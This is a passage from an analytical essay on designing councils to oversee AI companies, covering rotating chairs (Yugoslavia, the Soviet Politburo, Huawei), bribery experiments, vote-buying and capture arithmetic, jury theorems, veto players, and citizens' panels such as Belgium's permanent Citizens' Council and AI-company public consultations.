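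Slobodan Milošević, the leader of Serbia, broke the balance without sitting on the presidency. By 1989 his allies had taken over the leadership of Vojvodina, Kosovo and Montenegro. With Serbia's seat, this gave him influence over four of the eight votes. In March 1991 the army asked the presidency for emergency powers but didn't get the five votes it needed. Kosovo's member had broken with the Serbian side, and Serbia's parliament soon dismissed him from the presidency.

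Under the rota, Stipe Mesić, the Croatian member, was due to become chair of Yugoslavia's presidency on 15 May 1991. The other members still had to vote him in, which had always been a formality. Serbia's side argued that nobody could trust a Croat to preside over the country while Croatia was preparing to leave it. Mesić received four of the five votes he needed. The country had no head of state for six weeks, during which Slovenia and Croatia declared independence and fighting began in Slovenia.

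European mediators got Mesić into office at the start of July, but the army did not obey him. In October the four members on the Serbian side met without the others and took over the presidency's powers. Mesić formally held the authority of the office but had almost none in practice.

The blocked handover shows how an old formality can become a veto. If Mesić had taken office automatically on 15 May, his opponents would have needed five votes to stop him and would have had only four. The army might still have refused his orders, which no rule about the chair could have prevented. Two republics were also already leaving the federation, so the blocked handover did not destroy it by itself.

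### Bosnia's outside enforcer

The peace agreement that ended Bosnia's war in 1995 created a presidency with one Bosniak, one Croat and one Serb. Two members can outvote the third on many matters. But the outvoted member can declare that the decision harms a vital interest and refer it to legislators from the member's own region or ethnic group, who can annul it by a two-thirds vote. This arrangement makes it hard for any member to use the presidency against the other two, but it also lets any of them hold up the work of the state.

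Bosnia also had an enforcer, which the other three countries lacked. From 1997 foreign governments allowed the High Representative, the international official who oversees the peace agreement, to impose laws and dismiss elected politicians. High Representatives removed the Croat member of the presidency in 2001 and again in 2005. An enforcer with these powers can keep a rotation going among people who distrust one another, but Bosnian voters cannot remove the High Representative.

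### The Soviet party secretary

The Soviet Politburo, which had no rotation, shows that a rotation can overlook a modest office that its holder later makes powerful. Its members had equal votes and no formal leader. Stalin became general secretary in 1922. Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Brezhnev and the End of the Thaw* calls this a modest post at the time and says Stalin had to eliminate almost every other member of Lenin's Politburo to turn it into the office of the country's master.

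Stalin's advantage as party secretary was that his office filled party jobs across the country. The people in those jobs shaped the choice of delegates to the party congress, the congress elected the Central Committee, and the Central Committee elected the Politburo. By placing supporters in local posts, Stalin could eventually choose the colleagues who were meant to restrain him. Lenin warned in late 1922 that Stalin had gathered enormous power, but the other party leaders left him in the post.

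Khrushchev rose by the same route after Stalin's death, although he was initially second in line. In 1957 most members of the top committee voted to remove him. He insisted that only the larger Central Committee could do so. He had promoted many of its members, and it expelled his opponents instead. In 1964, after he had alienated many of its members, the Central Committee dismissed him. It also decided that one person should no longer head both the party and the government.

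*The USSR Oligarchy or Dictatorship*, written 54 years after the revolution, counts about two-thirds of that time as individual rule, with a period of collective rule after each leader fell or died. Brown points out that until March 1990 the Politburo could still have voted Mikhail Gorbachev out at a moment's notice. Gorbachev therefore spent hours persuading colleagues to accept reforms that threatened their interests, and once they had shared responsibility for a decision, they found it harder to resist.

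On an AI council, the comparable post might be a permanent secretary or head of security who hires the staff and decides who can use which system. That person could build a following while the chair rotated, so the members would need to rotate or divide the power of appointment as well.

### Huawei's rotating chairs

Huawei is the closest example in technology infrastructure. Its rotation began in 2004, according to Guo Ping, one of its senior executives, in Fortune's *Huawei's Guo Ping on his company's unusual governance structure* (2013). Consultants had helped Huawei set up an executive management team and proposed that the founder, Ren Zhengfei, chair it, but he did not want to.

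Under the next version, three deputy chairmen, Guo, Eric Xu and Ken Hu, took six-month turns as chief executive. In Converge Digest's *Huawei adopts rotating CEO structure*, Ren argues that a group can do the job better than one person who has to deal with many matters every day. He also worried about the company's survival. In an annual report message quoted in InvestSMART's *A collective of Huawei emperors*, he asked whether Huawei had "magical powers protecting it from collapse" when once-dominant competitors had disappeared.

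The executive on duty held the highest-ranking post for running the company and handling crises, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Switches to Rotating Chairman System With Ren Zhengfei Remaining CEO*, and called and led the meetings of senior executives. The off-duty executives stayed in the inner group that made decisions. But all three "rotating acting CEOs" worked under Ren, who was still the official chief executive, according to Fortune's *Huawei has been far from silent* (2013).

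In 2018 Huawei moved the rotation from the chief executive's job to the board. Caixin's *Huawei Rings Up Top-Level Management Changes* (2018) reports that the same three men would take six-month turns as rotating chairman, alongside a permanent chairman, Liang Hua, with Ren as the only chief executive. According to Li's *Huawei promotes founder's daughter management shuffle amid US woes*, Ren gave up his post as deputy chairman, and his daughter, the finance chief Sabrina Meng, became one of four deputies. Yicai Global reported at the time that Ren had a veto.

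Huawei's rotating chairs still serve six-month turns. Its *Notice on Rotating Chair Tenure* for 2026 announced that David Wang would hold the post from 1 April to 30 September and head the board and its executive committee. An earlier Huawei notice named Eric Xu to the same role for April to September 2025. Sabrina Meng served between the two, according to Converge Digest's *Huawei names David Wang as rotating chair succeeding Sabrina Meng*. Membership of the group also changes. In April 2026 Wang replaced Ken Hu as deputy chairman, a change Caixin's *Huawei Names Wang Tao Vice Chairman in Leadership Reshuffle* (2026) describes as part of a gradual generational shift.

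Huawei has changed its presiding officer twice a year for well over a decade and kept working, which is some evidence that short turns need not paralyse a very large technology company. It is weak evidence that rotation prevents power concentration, because the chairs took turns beneath the founder, Ren Zhengfei, who remained chief executive and, as of 2018, could veto decisions. A chair who refused to leave would have had to defeat Ren as well as the other deputies. Ren's daughter also took a turn in the chair, whereas Venice barred two members of one family from serving together on the Council of Ten. The head of an AI company could set up a similar rotation, describe it as shared leadership, and keep the final decision on the model weights.

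### A proposal to rotate chief executives

The economists Frey and Eichenberger (2021), in *Sollen CEOs rotieren?* ("Should CEOs rotate?"), propose a team of rotating chief executives as a general model for companies. They argue that a single chief executive's interests differ from those of the owners and the other top managers, that giving one person so much power is risky, and that replacing that person is expensive. They also see serious drawbacks in a management team that decides everything jointly. They argue that a rotating team combines the advantages of both arrangements without the disadvantages.

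This argument is based on incentives, and showing whether the advantages combine would require comparing companies with and without rotation. A rotating team could just as well combine the drawbacks, with abrupt changes of direction every few months and a closed group whose members protect one another. As with a council, an owner who picked every member could stay in control.

Bruno Frey has made a similar proposal for organisations run jointly by the state and private owners, and has separately proposed choosing chief executives partly by lottery. He concedes both ideas may seem "outlandish". The two could be combined, since drawing the team by lot from a pool of qualified people would make it harder for an owner or founder to fill it with loyalists.

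### A bribery experiment

Rotation can also break up corrupt relationships between officials and the people who depend on their decisions. The German government ordered regular staff rotation in sensitive posts in 1998, and *Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999) tested the idea in a laboratory in Bonn.

Participants played either a firm or an official for 30 rounds, with instructions that never mentioned bribery. In each round the firm could offer the official up to 9 talers, an invented currency later exchanged for cash. Making an offer cost 2 talers, and an accepted bribe was worth three times as much to the official as it cost the firm. Each accepted bribe carried a 0.3% chance of disqualification, in which case both players lost everything they had earned. The official then chose between an honest decision, which gave each of them 36 talers, and a manipulated one, which gave the firm 56 and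 the official 30. A manipulated decision also took 3 talers from each of the 16 other people in the session, 48 in all.

The official gained most by keeping the bribe and deciding honestly. If the firm paid 6 talers and the official returned the favour, both ended up with 48. If the official took the bribe but decided honestly, the official ended up with 54 and the firm with 28. Paying a bribe therefore made sense only if the firm trusted the official to return the favour. In a lasting relationship, an official who hopes for more bribes has a reason to do so.

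Abbink imitated staff rotation by re-matching 54 participants at random every round. He compared them with 18 fixed pairs that had played the same game in an earlier experiment.

| Average per round | Fixed pairs | Rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Bribe offered (talers) | 2.93 | 1.65 |
| Manipulated decisions | 43.3% | 14.3% |
| Earnings per participant (talers) | 29.59 | 32.22 |

Bribes fell by 44%. Manipulated decisions fell by 67%, because officials received fewer bribes and were also less likely to return the favour when they did receive one. Firms could no longer reward a particular official with another bribe in the next round.

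Later experiments support the effect on officials. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020) found that officials in both countries returned favours less often when they dealt with strangers. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) studied officials who had committed to rewarding bribes. Rotation did not change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer and so made fewer bad decisions.

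These results bear more directly on inspectors than on chairs. A regulator could move its inspectors between AI companies so that none of them spent years with the same executives. Some expertise would be lost, and Abbink's game did not include that loss or the cost of training. When the chair rotates within a seven-member council, a company can more easily keep dealing with the same people. It knows who will preside next and that the present chair will keep a vote, so if it wants a favour, it has good reason to cultivate all seven members.

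### What the cases have in common

Chairs left office on schedule when someone else could force them to or when they had little to gain by staying. Swiss presidents faced a parliament that controlled their re-election, Uruguay's chairs faced rivals inside and outside their own party, and Huawei's chairs answered to Ren. Milošević and Stalin gained power mainly by deciding who sat on the governing body and who worked for it, which a rule about the chair does not prevent.

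The evidence is too thin to estimate how often rotation works. A prosperous democracy, a federation close to civil war and a private company differ in far more than their rules about the chair, and no two of these bodies gave the chair the same powers under similar conditions. Writers also tend to pick their examples after they know the outcome. Switzerland is famous because its council lasted and Yugoslavia because its presidency collapsed, though in 1990, after eleven handovers on schedule, Yugoslavia would have looked like a success. Unremarkable councils that were quietly abolished are rarely studied.

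## How councils decide, and when a vote protects against capture

A council restrains its chair only if the other members can outvote the chair and their vote takes effect. That protection fails when the council is captured, meaning that enough members come to serve someone they should be checking. Bribes, threats, old loyalties and the hope of a future job can all lead to capture. The council's rules determine how many members a would-be ruler has to win over and how often honest members will fail to reach a decision.

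### One decision from start to finish

Suppose an AI company has built a model that can break into well-defended computer networks, and wants to sell access to the public. A council of seven must approve the release, and its chair sides with the company.

The chair can influence the result before anyone votes. Whoever writes the proposal can make the members choose between a full release and none, even if most of them would prefer to give access only to vetted security firms. If the rules allow a release to go ahead unless the council objects, the chair can let it through by leaving it off the agenda.

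The members then read the evidence. If all seven rely on one summary of the company's own safety tests, an omission in it misleads all of them, so the advisers who prepare the summary may influence the decision more than any single member's vote.

A quorum is the number of members who must attend for a decision to count. On a council of seven with a quorum of four, a majority of those present can be as few as three votes, and the chair could call the vote while three opponents are travelling. A quorum of six would let any two members prevent a decision by staying away. Requiring four yes votes regardless of attendance stops three members from deciding while others are away, because an absence then has the same effect as a no vote.

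Seven members cannot tie if they all vote, but six can. If the chair has a casting vote, the chair and two allies can approve the release against three opponents. Treating a tie as a refusal removes that advantage.

Finally, someone has to carry out the decision. If the company's engineers run the servers, the council can block a release only if it can see which models are running and cut off access to them. Otherwise the company controls the release, even though the council has formal authority over it.

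### The arithmetic of capture and deadlock

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the seven members independently has a 20% chance of secretly serving the company. The chance that exactly k of them do is C(7, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8⁷⁻ᵏ, where C(7, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of seven. Adding the results for k = 4 through 7 gives the chance that the company controls a majority, about 3.3%. This is about a sixth of the 20% risk with a single official who is equally likely to be captured.

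Most of this protection disappears if one person can control every member. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that whoever appoints or funds the council controls all seven members. The total risk of capture then rises from 0.033 to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.033, or about 0.13.

Requiring more votes may make a council harder to capture, but it also makes it easier for honest doubts to block a sound proposal. If each of seven members independently has a 10% chance of objecting to a sound proposal, a unanimity rule blocks it about 52% of the time (1 − 0.9⁷). The table compares the rules.

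| Votes needed to approve | Captured members can approve a release (independent capture only) | The same, with a 10% chance of shared capture | Honest objections block a sound proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.3% | 13.0% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 10.4% | 2.6% |
| 6 | 0.04% | 10.0% | 15.0% |
| 7 | 0.001% | 10.0% | 52.2% |

Requiring five votes instead of four cuts the risk from members being captured independently to about one-seventh, and it blocks few sound proposals. But no voting rule can bring the total risk below 10% as long as one appointer or funder might control every member.

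A high threshold also protects only against captured members forcing an action. Suppose the model is already on sale and the honest members want to withdraw it. If withdrawal takes five votes, three captured members can block it, and the chance of having at least three is about 15% even if members are captured independently. If it takes all seven votes, one captured member is enough, and the chance rises to 79%. An AI council should therefore require more votes to release a model than to stop one.

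### How to buy a majority cheaply

A buyer can plan capture, and *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) shows that a committee can cost less to corrupt than one person. Suppose a dangerous release would cause each of the seven members harm worth 100, so all of them oppose it. The company offers each member 1 for a yes vote, plus another 100 if that vote decides the result. Each member then gains 1 by voting yes, whether the vote makes no difference or is decisive and brings 101 along with the harm of 100. All seven therefore vote yes, nobody's vote is decisive, and the company pays 7 in total. A single regulator's decision is always decisive, so the same offer would cost the company 101.

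This result holds for committees of any size and for every voting rule except unanimity. Under unanimity every yes vote is decisive, and the company would have to pay 707. The scheme also requires that members care only about the outcome, trust the buyer's promises and cannot make binding agreements with one another. The buyer must be able to see how each member voted.

A buyer can exploit the same weakness with simpler bribes. Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2024), in *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences*, study a buyer who pays each member only for that member's own vote and does not know how strongly each objects. In their example, a proposal needs two votes out of three to pass, and the harm to each member is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. To guarantee success by bribing two members, the buyer must pay each of them 1, for a total of 2. Bribing all three guarantees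 it for a total only slightly above 8/9.

The third bribe lowers the price because each member becomes less likely to cast the deciding vote. If members accept whenever the harm to them is below some level v, each member's vote decides the outcome with probability 2v(1 − v). A member whose harm is exactly v therefore expects to lose 2v²(1 − v) by voting yes. This loss is at most 8/27, so a bribe just above 8/27 persuades everyone.

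Louis-Sidois and Musolff suggest that a chief executive could win over a board with small favours in this way. In their model, the buyer bribes at least about 1.5 times as many members as the voting rule requires, or everyone if the committee is smaller than that. If the harm can vary enough between members, the buyer bribes everyone, whatever the committee's size. A lopsided vote therefore doesn't prove that the members honestly agree.

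Both papers are theoretical, and real council members have consciences and reputations. But Dal Bó cites an estimate that certain American interest groups receive political benefits worth about 10,000 times what they spend on influence, which cheaply bought votes could help to explain.

### Is a majority more likely to be right?

Honest members can still make mistakes. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, gave the classic argument for trusting a group. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), his theorem applies to a majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. The majority's chance of being right then rises toward certainty as the group grows. If each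 member is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 87% of the time in a group of seven and 97% of the time in a group of 21.

A decision about releasing a model can violate each of these conditions. Whether the model can get into a hospital's network has a correct answer, but how much risk patients should bear for better software depends partly on values. Members also differ in skill, and adding less skilled ones can make a council less reliable.

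Independence is the hardest condition to meet. Members who never speak to one another can still make the same mistake if they read the same misleading report. *Epistemic Democracy With Defensible Premises* gives the example of economic advisers in 2007, who held the same theories and saw the same apparently safe bank balance sheets.

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, calculate how often a majority is right when all members share the same evidence. Let q be the chance that the evidence points to the right answer, and M the chance that most members interpret it properly. The majority is right with probability qM + (1 − q)(1 − M). The second term covers cases where most members misread misleading evidence and so reach the right answer by luck. If q is 90% and each member interprets the evidence properly 70% of the time, a council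 of seven is right about 80% of the time and a council of 21 about 88%. With this evidence, no council can be right more than 90% of the time, however large it is. An AI council may therefore improve its accuracy more by adding a second, separate set of safety tests than by adding members.

Deference does similar damage. If three members always copy the chair, those four votes decide every outcome. The council is then right only as often as the chair, 70% of the time instead of 87%. It is also as easy to capture as the chair, so the risk in the earlier calculation rises from 3.3% back to 20%.

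### Veto players and the power to propose

A veto player is a person or group whose agreement is necessary to change existing policy. In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, the political scientist George Tsebelis (1995) argues that change becomes harder as veto players become more numerous, as their views move further apart, and as groups such as parties become more united internally. Every member of a council that needs unanimity is a veto player, while no single member has a veto if a majority is enough.

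*Veto Players* (Tsebelis, 2002) calls the resulting difficulty of making large changes "policy stability" and treats it as neither good nor bad. People who dislike the present policy will want a system that can change it quickly, and people who like it will not. For an AI council, the effect depends on what happens to the model when members cannot agree. Deadlock protects the public from a dangerous release if the model stays unreleased, but it protects the company if the model stays on sale.

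Deadlock can also shift power to people outside the deadlocked body. Tsebelis argues that bureaucrats and judges act more independently when politicians cannot change the law, and that a presidential system unable to solve its problems may give way to military rule. On an AI council, the people who run the systems day to day would probably gain the most power. *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs*, a paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, notes that researchers usually take for granted that a government with more veto players keeps its commitments better but adapts more slowly.

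Tsebelis also explains why it matters who makes the proposal. An agenda setter who makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer will choose their favorite among the proposals the others would accept. Imagine a scale of possible releases from 0 (no release) to 10 (anyone can download the model weights). The seven members' ideals are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 9. The model is unreleased, so each member votes for any proposal that is closer to their ideal than 0 is.

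If the member at 8 is the chair and needs four votes, they have to win over the member at 4, who will accept anything below 8. The chair therefore gets almost exactly the release they wanted. If the member at 1 makes the proposal instead, a release of 1 passes unanimously. If anyone can offer amendments, the council should settle on 4, because a majority prefers it to every alternative.

Requiring more votes weakens the chair, who sets the agenda. The chair can get a release of just under 6 when five votes are needed, but just under 2 when the vote must be unanimous.

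### Are councils too slow for AI?

A common objection to councils is that AI moves too fast for them. The economist Alan Blinder also had the impression that committees are slow after serving as vice chairman of the US Federal Reserve, where a committee sets interest rates. Blinder and Morgan (2000), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One?*, tested this impression in two experiments, each with 20 groups of five students who played a game alone and then together.

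In one experiment, a computer drew balls from an imaginary urn that was half red and half blue. At some point in the first ten draws, the mixture changed to 70% of one colour, and the players had to work out which colour. They earned 60 points for a right answer and lost one point for each draw they waited after the change. In the other, students set interest rates in a simulated economy, trying to keep unemployment near 5% and inflation near 2% after a hidden shock.

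| | Alone | Group of five |
|---|---|---|
| Urn: correct colour | 84.3% | 89.3% |
| Urn: draws between the change and the guess | 6.40 | 6.60 |
| Economy: first interest rate change in the right direction | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| Economy: simulated quarters between the shock and the first change | 2.45 | 2.30 |

The groups were more accurate, and neither difference in delay was statistically significant. But Blinder and Morgan measured delay in pieces of information rather than minutes, and were "quite certain" that groups took more actual time.

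*Leadership in Groups* (Blinder and Morgan, 2008) later repeated the interest rate game with 252 students at Berkeley. Groups again scored higher than individuals, without waiting for more data than individuals did, and groups of eight did only slightly better than groups of four. *Committees versus individuals* (Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot, 2002) found in a similar experiment that groups did better partly because they cancelled out bad play and partly because members learned from one another's choices. Being able to discuss the decision did not seem to matter.

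The first experiments also compared majority rule with unanimity, and the two differed little in speed or accuracy. Once three or four students agreed, the others almost always went along immediately. Unanimity may therefore deadlock less often than the 52% calculated earlier, at least among strangers with no outside interests to defend. But members who give way so easily also provide less of the independent judgment that makes a majority reliable.

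The Berkeley experiment also tested whether having a chair helped. In about half the groups, the student with the best individual score became leader, with double pay and a casting vote. These groups did no better than the rest. But ties were rare, and a 90-minute session gave leaders little time to earn respect or build a following. Real chairs can have far more influence. Blinder and Morgan cite a statistical estimate that the views of Arthur Burns, a former Federal Reserve chairman, carried about as much weight as those of all the other members of its interest rate committee combined. At the Bank of England, Governor Mervyn King sometimes let his committee outvote him.

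These results weaken the objection when a decision depends mainly on waiting for evidence. Testing a new model before release takes time, and a council may need no more test results than one person would. Blinder and Morgan also thought their players tended to decide too early, so a little more patience would have helped.

The experiments provide much less evidence about members who want different things, because all the players in a group shared one goal and one score. Members of an AI council may represent rival companies or governments, and Tsebelis's theory predicts the most delay in that case. A council that takes an afternoon to assemble also can't stop a cyberattack that lasts ten minutes. Someone needs the authority to suspend a model immediately and let the council review the decision afterwards, although emergency powers are also dangerous.

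### Choosing members and recording their votes

Giving several people the power of appointment protects well against shared capture only when combined with a higher voting threshold. The next table shows how often captured members could approve a release. It assumes that each appointer independently has a 10% chance of controlling everyone they pick and that, as before, every other member has a 20% chance of capture.

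| Who appoints the seven members | Four votes needed | Five votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 13.0% | 10.4% |
| Three people, picking three, two and two | 14.3% | 5.1% |
| Seven people, picking one each | 10.2% | 2.1% |

With a bare majority, three appointers are slightly riskier than one because there are more people who might be corrupt. The two or three members a corrupt appointer chooses need only one or two other votes to win. If a release takes five votes, three appointers halve the risk of capture compared with one, and seven cut it by four-fifths.

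The calculation assumes that all the captured members work for the same person. The risk would be lower if corrupt appointers wanted different things, because the members they appointed would not vote together. It would be higher if the appointers all depended on one company or party.

Staggered terms limit how many seats one official can fill. If a council's seven members serve seven-year terms and one seat opens each year, an official who makes every appointment for four years fills four seats, a majority. With fourteen-year terms, a seat opens every two years and the same official fills only two. But longer terms also keep a captured member in place longer, so the council needs a way to remove members for misconduct without relying on whoever appointed them.

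Whether votes should be secret depends on what keeps members honest. Dal Bó finds that secrecy works best when members care mainly about the outcome, because a briber cannot check how they voted. Open voting works better when members suffer personally for voting the wrong way, for example by losing their seats. They suffer that loss even if their vote doesn't change the outcome, so a tiny bribe is no longer enough. When Dal Bó wrote in 2004, the European Central Bank kept its votes secret, while the Bank of England, the Bank of Japan and the Federal Reserve published theirs.

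Named votes with written reasons make sense for deciding whether to release a dangerous model if council members answer to a parliament that can refuse to reappoint them. A vote to remove the chair should be secret, because the chair may be able to punish opponents. The council should announce only whether that vote passed, since a unanimous count would reveal how everyone voted. In either case, members can write down their opinions before they hear the chair's, which makes it harder for them to defer to the chair.

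Each member should also have the right to put items on the agenda and to propose amendments. In the release-scale example, allowing amendments moves the result from almost 8 to 4. The right to add items prevents a chair from keeping a request to withdraw a model off the agenda. A captured member could abuse this right by filling every meeting with trivial business, so the rules might guarantee each member one item per meeting and require a second member's support for any more.

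## What citizens' panels can decide about AI

A citizens' panel, which many organisers call a citizens' assembly, is a group chosen by lottery to reflect the population. It hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations or decisions. The lottery replaces the appointments used to fill a council, where whoever controls the appointers may control the votes. More than 40 organisations in over 25 countries run such panels, according to *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024). *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) proposes using them for AI.

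### From the invitation to the recommendation

Organisers usually hold two draws. As *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) describes, they first post invitations to a large random sample of residents, then draw the members from those who volunteer. Most people decline, potentially more than 90% according to Niessen and Reuchamps (2020) in *Institutionalising Citizen Deliberation in Parliament*, so an organiser who wants 100 members and some choice among volunteers must send well over a thousand letters.

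The second draw is normally stratified: organisers set quotas for traits such as age, sex, region and education, and draw a panel that meets them. Without quotas, a population split evenly between graduates and non-graduates could by chance produce a panel of only graduates. But quotas can't cover every combination of traits. Four age groups, two sexes, nine districts and three levels of education make 216 combinations, which is more than the number of seats on most panels.

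The members then meet several times over weeks or months. They read a briefing, question experts and interest groups, and talk in small groups led by a facilitator, who keeps the discussion on topic and makes sure quiet members get to speak. The groups draft recommendations, and the whole panel amends them and votes. In German-speaking Belgium, panels aim for consensus but can adopt recommendations with a four-fifths majority, and they attach minority opinions to the final text.

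### Why a lottery is hard to pack

If 20% of a country's people would always side with a particular AI company, and a panel of 100 were drawn at random directly from the whole population, the company's supporters would get an average of 100 × 0.2 = 20 seats. The standard deviation, which measures how far the number typically falls from that average, is √(100 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 4, so they would usually get between 16 and 24 seats. A majority of 51 is nearly eight standard deviations above the average and has a chance of less than one in 100 billion. On the council of seven discussed earlier, where each member also had a 20% chance of serving the company, the chance of a captured majority was 3.3%.

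Much of the difference comes from the size of the panel. The lottery also prevents anyone from choosing loyal members or bribing them before the draw. A four-fifths voting rule removes some of this protection, because 21 members out of 100 can then block a recommendation, and the company's supporters would have at least that many seats about 44% of the time.

The calculation also assumes that everyone accepts the invitation. If 10% of the company's supporters accept but only 3% of other people do, supporters make up about 45% of the volunteers. A plain draw from those volunteers gives supporters a majority about 16% of the time. Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020) offer a partial remedy in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*. They estimate how likely each volunteer was to take part and adjust the draw so that everyone in the population has a nearly equal chance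 of a seat. This works for traits that organisers can measure. Public surveys record age and education but not loyalty to an AI company. Organisers could ask volunteers what they think of AI and set a quota for that too, though some might lie.

The software that makes the final draw can also be a weak point, because many panels may satisfy the same quotas and the software chooses among them. In *Maximally Random Sortition*, de Azevedo and Gölz (2026) designed algorithms that spread the chances as evenly as possible over all the panels that qualify. They studied how well the algorithms resist manipulation, tested them on data from real assembly lotteries and put one on a website for organisers. An organiser who runs the draw in private could still repeat it until a panel they favour comes up, so the draw should happen once and in public.

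### What an organiser can still influence

Someone who cannot choose a panel's members can still limit what it decides by choosing the question. If a government asks a panel which tests a company should run before releasing a model, the members have little room to answer that the company shouldn't release it at all.

The briefing matters as much, because most members will know little about the subject when they arrive and all of them read the same documents. Dietrich and List's limit on groups that share their evidence therefore applies to a panel of 100 as much as to a council of seven. Choosing the experts who brief the panel is especially delicate in AI, because many of the people who know the most advanced systems work for the developers or need their permission to study them.

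Facilitators can push a group toward agreement. Observers of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, a panel of 150 people, reported in *Deliberating on Climate Action* (2021) that its steering board was in sustained contact with the members, that technical and legal experts contributed heavily, and that a strong emphasis on consensus left little room for dissent. The panel approved 149 measures, but that number does not show how many the members would have proposed on their own.

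Officials who receive a citizens' panel's recommendations can delay them, weaken them or say they are already doing what the panel wants. A panel that disbands after a few months can do little to stop this.

### A permanent council in Belgium

The German-speaking Community of Belgium, a self-governing region of about 77,000 people, tried to solve this problem with a permanent body. In February 2019 its parliament voted unanimously to create a Citizens' Council of 24 people, drawn by lot from former panel members. Niessen and Reuchamps, who helped to design the system, describe its rules. Under the original law, members served 18 months, and a third of them left every six months. The chair has only organisational duties and serves for at most six months, and men and women must alternate in the role.

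The council's main power is over the agenda. It selects the topics, writes the question for each panel and sets the panel's size at between 25 and 50 people. It also appoints the moderators and the committee that prepares the briefing. Council members, who are drawn from the public, therefore make many of the decisions that an organiser could otherwise use to steer a panel. A permanent secretary from the parliament's staff handles the practical arrangements under the council's supervision.

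The council also follows up on the panels' recommendations. A parliamentary committee and the responsible minister must discuss every recommendation with the panel in public, give reasons for each refusal and return a year later to report progress. They do not have to accept the recommendations, since Belgian constitutional law leaves members of parliament free to decide for themselves. In *Agenda-setting and Monitoring Citizens' Assemblies*, Gebauer, Sautter and colleagues counted the official responses to the first two panels.

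| Response | Care | Inclusive education |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted in full | 2 | 6 |
| Accepted with minor changes | 3 | 4 |
| Accepted with major changes | 4 | 7 |
| Judged to exist already | 4 | 5 |
| Refused | 0 | 9 |
| Total | 13 | 31 |

Politicians accepted 8 of the 44 recommendations in full, and some of those matched reforms already under way. When politicians made major changes to a recommendation, they sometimes defeated its purpose. For example, the care panel wanted several kinds of nursing course that students could easily move between. The government worried about the quality of the training and instead made entry easier for students who already had a lower care qualification.

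Mehr Demokratie, which campaigns for such panels, gives a more favourable picture in *Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact*. It counts 41 recommendations from the first four panels that the parliament adopted whole or in modified form. Twenty of them came from the housing panel, which had made 45, according to the group's *45 ideas on the future of housing*. The care panel's work led to staffing standards and relatives' councils in care homes. According to Carnegie UK's *The Ostbelgien Model* (2026), one panel proposed a partial ban on smartphones in schools, a later group proposed a total ban, and a ban took effect in 2025.

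The parliament has since taken back some control of the agenda. BRF, the region's public broadcaster, reported a change in the law that lets the parliament's leadership propose topics, with the council choosing from three. Velghe, Bottin and colleagues (2025), in *The Ostbelgien Model*, write that at least one topic must now come from the parliament. They see a benefit if citizens can comment before a policy is settled, but advise watching how much control the parliament gains. They also found that the council had become more active than the law required, with its representatives meeting ministers and sitting in on committees. In November 2026 a panel on land use submitted 13 recommendations, which a committee was due to discuss in public on 14 December, according to BRF's *13 Empfehlungen* (2026).

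### What France did with 149 proposals

President Emmanuel Macron promised to send the French climate convention's proposals "without filters" to parliament, to a referendum or straight into regulation. He kept the right to reject three and committed to the other 146. The German broadcaster DW reported that the bill sent to parliament contained fewer than half of the proposals.

In *Climate law analysis*, the consultancy Carbone 4 found that the government included 18 proposals unchanged, adopted 105 only in part and left out 26. LSE's *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* put the share implemented at 20% and concluded that the convention had achieved more than people generally assumed. The counts differ partly because analysts must decide when a proposal adopted in a weaker form still counts as implemented.

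In both countries, elected politicians kept the final decision. Belgium has the advantage that its politicians must explain each refusal to the people who made the proposal, and a standing body is there to hear the explanation. Macron's promise went further than anything in the Belgian law, but the convention could not enforce it.

### Public input to AI companies

AI companies have also consulted the public, on terms the companies set. In 2022 Meta, with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in small online groups to discuss bullying in virtual reality. Meta held two more of these community forums, in 2023 and 2024, each with more than 1,000 people, on generative AI. They discussed what chatbots should disclose to users and how long companies should keep data. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In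 AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore regards the forums as proof that large-scale deliberation works, but calls those on AI one-off pilots that measured sentiment.

In a 2023 experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants voted on one another's statements on an online platform and could add their own. The researchers turned the most widely supported statements into a written constitution and trained a model on it. In some areas the model's answers were less biased than those of a model trained on Anthropic's own rules. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. But in January 2026 it published a new constitution, which Landemore says was written by a small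 internal team with input from the model and a few outside experts.

In 2023 OpenAI funded ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to build prototypes for collecting public views on AI. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could have supported. In August 2025 OpenAI reported on another exercise, in which more than 1,000 people from several countries judged how its models should behave. The company compared their views with its Model Spec, decided itself which disagreements justified a change, and revised some passages.

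Anthropic's largest consultation involved the least deliberation. Over one week in 2025, an AI interviewer asked nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped for from it. They were a sample of customers, and none heard evidence or one another's arguments.

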